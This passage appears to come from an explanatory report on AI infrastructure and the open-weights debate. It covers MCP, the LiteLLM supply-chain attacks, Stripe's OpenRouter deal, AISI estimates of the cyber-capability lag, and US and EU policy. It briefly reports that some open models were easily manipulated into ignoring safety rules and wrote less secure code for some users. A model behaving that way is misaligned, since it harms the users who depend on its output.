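Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly. By December 2025 it worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). That month Anthropic gave the protocol to a new fund within the Linux Foundation that it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Developers were downloading MCP's programming kits 97 million times a month at the time, and the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a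 month in July. The two totals may cover different kits, so they are weaker evidence that MCP has become a common standard than the fact that rivals adopted it.

MCP no longer belongs to one vendor, and its maintainers kept their roles after the transfer. However, large vendors have the most say in the foundation that now owns it. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's direction, budget and choice of new projects.

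A shared protocol also changes over time. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls the July 2026 version the largest update since launch. That version removed the sessions that had tied an agent to one copy of a server, so some developers had to rewrite their connections. The project now promises at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature. The new version also lets a server ask for confirmation in the middle of a task, which the wholesaler could use before a payment.

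### Routers and gateways

A gateway passes a company's requests to many models, translating each one into the vendor's format. It also holds the access keys and records spending. A router chooses which model or provider handles each request. Companies can run LiteLLM themselves as a gateway, while OpenRouter is a hosted service that does both jobs. Demirer and colleagues argue that such services increase competition by making switching easier. The services also let a customer name a backup model in case the first one fails.

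Routing can save a lot of money. At Menlo's average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones, sending 70 percent of the work to an open model would reduce the average to

0.3 × $0.70 + 0.7 × $0.13 ≈ $0.30

OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee on prepaid credits raises this to about $0.32, still less than half the closed model's price. The wholesaler would first have to find out which invoices the cheaper model reads correctly, since one wrong payment could cost more than switching saved.

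The effect on reliability is less obvious, because every request now depends on the gateway as well. Suppose each of two vendors works a fraction p of the time, their failures are independent, and the gateway works a fraction g of the time. The agent then works

g × [1 − (1 − p)²]

of the time. This is better than using one vendor directly if g is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − p). For vendors that work 99.5 percent of the time, the gateway has to work just over 99.5 percent of the time too. OpenRouter probably passes this test. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History* lists seven outages between April 14 and September 4, 2026, totalling seven hours and 13 minutes, or about 0.2 percent of the period. The September one, which lasted well over two hours, affected only video generation and batch jobs.

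When a gateway fails, though, it can cut off every vendor at once. On February 17 and 19, 2026, OpenRouter had outages of 38 and 35 minutes because a service it used to check customers' keys failed. At the worst point on the first day, 80 to 90 percent of requests failed. Having many providers didn't help, because the requests failed before OpenRouter could route them. OpenRouter (2026) admitted that its misleading error messages had led some customers to waste time checking their own keys.

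A gateway is also an attractive target for thieves, since it may hold the keys to every vendor a company uses. LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to Mozilla.ai's article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines, but the summary is AI-generated, so its figures need some caution.

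It happened again in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM accidentally exposed a key in May and removed the file containing it without cancelling the key. The attacker used the key to get control of the project's code, then published a malicious version that was downloaded about 49,000 times in two hours. Within four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

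Companies could have avoided the March attack by locking LiteLLM to a specific version, as its official packaged edition did. That would also have protected them in October if they had waited before upgrading. Checking the digital signature would not have been enough, because LiteLLM's own release system had signed the malicious version.

### OpenRouter and Stripe

Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter on August 19, 2026. The companies did not disclose the price, but the reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) range from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier. In Stripe's announcement, OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, said developers needed "a neutral layer" to manage many models.

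Stripe does not sell a frontier model of its own, so it has less reason to favour a particular model than Google or Amazon would. But a router can favour vendors for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues note that OpenRouter arranges discounts and early trials with model developers, and that its public rankings are influential. A customer who lets OpenRouter choose the model would find it hard to tell whether it chose on quality or because of a commercial deal.

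Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls OpenRouter a "strategic control point", where businesses find, compare, use and pay for AI. Stripe already sells billing to many AI companies, so some of them may come to rely on it both to collect payments and to access models. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggests instead that routing may become a commodity, something many companies sell at a similar price. Stripe could then accept low margins on routing and benefit from the customer relationships.

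A customer's own choices partly determine how dependent it becomes on OpenRouter. The wholesaler can replace OpenRouter by changing an address and some code if it has accounts with two vendors and its own rules for choosing between them. If it instead buys everything with OpenRouter credits and relies on automatic routing, it would have to open new accounts, get them through security review and work out which models had handled its requests.

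### Why vendors bundle models with agent software

Gateways make it easier to separate models from the rest of a system, but model vendors increasingly sell the two together. Anthropic sells a programming agent called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for use in Codex. Training a model with particular tools can make it better at using them, but the advantage may not carry over to agent software with different tools.

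Subscriptions can tie a model to its vendor's agent software more tightly than technology does. Anthropic's Pro and Max plans give customers a large amount of Claude use for a flat monthly price. Programmers had been using these plans with outside agent software, some of which, according to VentureBeat, was disguised as Anthropic's own. Anthropic blocked the practice, giving technical instability as the main reason. On April 4, 2026, it also stopped the plans from covering OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and said it would do the same for other outside software.

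Customers could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid separately. The Next Web (2026) reported that for some, this meant paying up to 50 times as much as before. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. *Anthropic Blocks Third-Party Claude Access* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

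Cherny's reason is plausible, since a flat price works only if most customers use far less than the maximum, and an agent can run all night. But Claude Code can also run for long periods, so heavy use alone doesn't explain why a plan should cover Claude Code and not outside agents. Outside software may use the cache less efficiently and so cost Anthropic more for the same work. Anthropic also gains if customers get used to Claude Code. In May it allowed outside agents on paid plans again, with a separate monthly credit, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using the new limits to attract heavy users to Codex. Competition may limit how much either company can restrict its plans.

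Memory is harder to separate from the vendor. If the wholesaler stores its conversations with OpenAI, it can send a short reference to earlier work and OpenAI will supply the rest, but another vendor's model can't read that reference. Customers who don't want to store the model's reasoning on OpenAI's servers can have it returned in encrypted form, which they can keep but can't read. In February 2026 LiteLLM found that this encrypted reasoning didn't work across OpenAI accounts belonging to different organisations, because OpenAI ties it to the one that created it. Hiding the reasoning hinders distillation, but it also means that an agent loses part of its work if it changes vendors halfway through a task.

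There is little evidence on whether mixed systems do worse. The LiteLLM compatibility table describes a daily test that LiteLLM runs of Claude Code through its gateway. Messages, tool use and caching all worked with Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. With OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, messages and tool use worked, but the table showed no pass for caching. The tests check only whether a feature works at all, not how well the agent does its job.

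One older result supports combining parts from different vendors. In September 2025 the startup Factory reported that its agent software, Droid, completed about 59 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work with text commands. Anthropic's Claude Code completed about 43 percent, and both used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. Factory was promoting its own product, and both companies have since changed their software. Still, a vendor does not necessarily make the best agent software for its own model. The wholesaler could run a few hundred past invoices through a vendor's complete package and through its own combination, then compare errors and cost per invoice.

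## Whether many developers are safer than few

Customers and criminals alike can keep using a model they have downloaded, whatever the developer later decides. Some people think powerful AI is safest when many organisations have it, while others think developers should never publish the weights of their most capable models.

### The argument for wide distribution

The case for spreading AI widely has three premises and a conclusion:

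1. Powerful AI gives whoever controls it power over other people.
2. It is dangerous for a few companies or states to have that much power.
3. Releasing a model's weights reduces their control, because others can then run and change the model without permission.
4. Open release therefore makes people safer, unless it creates greater dangers of another kind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a more everyday power, that of deciding what a model will refuse to do. The developer of a closed model holds that power alone, while anyone can change an open model. Hugging Face benefited from this openness when it turned to GLM after its break-in.

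The third premise is the weakest, because weights are of little use without chips. Suppose OpenAI used half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 to run a model the size of Amazon's Ergo, which needs about 32 chips per copy. It could run about 27,000 copies at once, while a company with 320 chips could run ten. With the same weights, OpenAI could do about 2,700 times as much work. Bostrom similarly argued that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, differences in computing and data decide who leads, so influence over AI follows existing wealth and political power more closely.

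This objection narrows the argument but does not defeat it. Ten copies of an open model may be enough to keep a hospital's software running after a vendor cuts off service, so open release limits a developer's power to refuse service or dictate what a model may say. Open release does much less to limit power that comes from scale, such as the ability to run thousands of copies on research or surveillance.

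Openness could also help a small group win control. If each developer has to make every discovery itself, a large group has a more than proportional advantage. If everything except the last idea is public, each group's chance of finding that idea is roughly proportional to its size. For example, if one group is ten times as big as another and chances under secrecy are proportional to the square of size, the small group's chance is 1 in 101 under secrecy and 1 in 11 under openness. Bostrom thought the result would depend on whether computing or ideas were the bottleneck. So far computing looks like the bigger bottleneck, because testing ideas takes so many chips.

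Many AI systems also wouldn't necessarily keep one another in check. Bostrom warned that systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to be more varied, because people can customise them. R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of a DeepSeek model, gives Bostrom some support, because some of DeepSeek's original refusals came back when researchers compressed it. One case can't settle the question, but most enterprise spending on open models goes to Kimi, so a hidden flaw in one model could affect a large share of users.

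### Whether outsiders make models safer

Supporters of openness also argue that outside researchers find flaws that developers miss. Bostrom suggested that this would help safety more than capability, because a developer soon notices when a model can't do a task but can fool itself for much longer about whether the model is safe.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which Chinese open-weight models were much easier than American ones to manipulate into ignoring their safety rules. It also notes that several of the Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. A company that knows this can check the code more carefully or choose another model.

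Testers could have found these flaws through an API. Other research, including the work on R1 1776, requires the weights because customers can't compress a closed model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues add that once a developer retires a closed model, researchers can't repeat experiments on it.

However, a developer can let outsiders inspect a model without releasing it to everyone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A few hired auditors will try fewer things than thousands of independent researchers would. But when auditors find a flaw in a closed model, the developer can correct it for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people already have.

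### The argument for restricting release

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Some models can help people do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems.
2. The developer of a closed model can make this harder by monitoring use, blocking requests and banning users.
3. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.
4. Developers should therefore keep the weights of such models private.

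The evidence for the third premise is good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model.

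The second premise is less certain, because safeguards on closed models also fail. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI to plan attacks, and that most of the AI they used was closed.

Kapoor and colleagues' main objection is that the argument leaves out a comparison. A release matters only if it lets people do harm that they could not have done anyway:

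marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much open models add to the risk of misuse. An analyst should identify the threat and who would carry it out, measure how much of this harm already happens, and describe the existing defences. The analyst should then show what open models add, judge how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some of these steps incomplete.

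Comparing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to that of existing technology, does not always favour open release. In early 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged this risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. It judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and existing defences were weak.

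Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software flaws is now out of date. They assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. They also knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models in such attacks. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China described break-ins at several South Korean banks that autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but not whether this attacker would have failed with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

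Applying the test to one release at a time is also a problem. If each open model is slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, even if a dozen releases together added a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### Openness and the race between developers

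Bostrom worried more about competition between developers than about criminals. He argued that openness would leave developers closer together in the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and research ideas promptly.

A developer with a long lead could pause to make its system safe without losing that lead. Bostrom gives the example of a team that needs six more months for safety work after finishing the rest of its system. In a close race, a less careful competitor could overtake the team during those months. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable could also let a competitor get ahead.

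A larger number of developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be careless. If each of n developers independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^n

This gives 27 percent for three developers and 72 percent for twelve. Real developers watch and influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, but agreeing to slow down is still harder for twelve companies than for three.

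Current lags suggest that a leading developer could pause only briefly before losing its lead. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a leader that paused for six months would end up two months behind them if their developers kept up their current pace. Those developers would probably slow down without new leading models to copy and distil. But the leader's closed competitors are even closer, so ending open releases would not by itself let the leader pause for six months and stay ahead.

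Publishing weights is also a narrower kind of openness than Bostrom had in mind, so it probably affects the race less than it would if developers published their code and experiments too.

Bostrom saw benefits in some kinds of openness. Developers who expect to share in the gains even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. But a promise to share has this effect only if others believe it, and Meta's policy changes give them reason to doubt such promises. Bostrom was most confident about sharing safety techniques, which developers can often do without giving away the model.

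### What the lag in cyber capability means

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short security tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. The model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

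AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so the tests are a poor guide to how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company.

Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 came from different tests, so the higher number does not show that the gap had widened again.

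A lag can be used to predict when an ability will become available without safeguards:

date in an open model = date in a closed model + lag

Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and the company judged it too dangerous for general release. AISI's range implies that a comparable open model would appear between August and November. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. But their five-month figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate, covers only one ability and relies on a report from one of Z.ai's competitors.

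AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. The time they have to spare is

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to make repairs

If a hospital waits one month for access and needs four months to update its systems, a seven-month lag leaves it two months to spare. With a four-month lag, it finishes a month too late. If the closed developer keeps its model to itself, outside defenders may get no warning.

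Defenders can use open models too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, which supports Papadatos's concern about slow updates.

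The same lag limits what developers can achieve by restricting closed models. If a company lets only approved customers use a dangerous ability and an open model offers it five months later, the restriction has delayed wider access by five months. That delay may be very valuable if defenders use it well. To keep the ability restricted for longer, governments would have to stop open developers, including those in China, from releasing models that have it.

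### The American debate over a ban

The American debate in 2026 was mostly about Chinese models rather than open weights in general. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, officials considered several ways to discourage its use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios, lists limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and security warnings.

The Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. According to the article, listing them would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems doubtful for weights that anyone can download. Z.ai was already on the list, yet Hugging Face, an American company, was able to use its GLM model.

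No broad ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a milder measure (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. It was unclear how much support the idea had.

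The House committees proposed going further, by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and by building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Congress was already considering a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in September (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Even a limited ban would be hard to enforce, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products. The committees also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, which would help only if suppliers knew and reported where their models came from.

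On August 4 the White House showed leading developers a framework for voluntary government tests of models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report citing American media, says the framework covered closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities and left out American open-weight models, at least at first.

This seems backwards, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. It makes more sense while open models trail closed ones, because the government will probably have already tested closed models with similar abilities. It would leave a serious gap if an open developer took the lead. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested testing all powerful models.

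### The proposed safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade between the government and the leading American developers. The developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In return for this "safe harbour", they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan around American models, and competition between hosts would keep prices low.

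Applying the marginal-risk test could make this fairly safe. A model no more capable than the best existing open models would add little danger, although its own weaknesses would still need testing. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, so a year-old closed model might qualify. Evaluators would have to test it after trying to remove its safeguards, since users could do the same.

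Developers may still refuse the trade, because a safe harbour would have to be worth more to them than the secrecy they gave up. They hold back even their older models partly because they fear distillation, and publishing the weights would make that easier by revealing the full output probabilities that an API normally hides.

### How pending bills and European law treat open release

Three American bills pending in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The regulator could order a company to shut down a closed model at any time. An order against an open-weight model would be fully effective only if it came before release.

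The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which is early enough to stop an open release. It might make open release of the strongest models rare, because a regulator who can't reverse a mistaken approval has a strong reason to refuse. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Its July version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), varied the duties with the developer's size, so a small company could face lighter rules for a capable open model even though its weights would be just as hard to recall. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For an open model, a court might have to decide whether the original developer or a company that later retrained it was responsible.

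The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of some open models. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts them from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

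The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk, or many models that people casually call open source. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require large users to get a separate agreement, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify. DeepSeek-R1 has an MIT licence and was trained with less than half the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model like it could qualify however capable it was, unless the Commission classified it as a systemic risk on other grounds.
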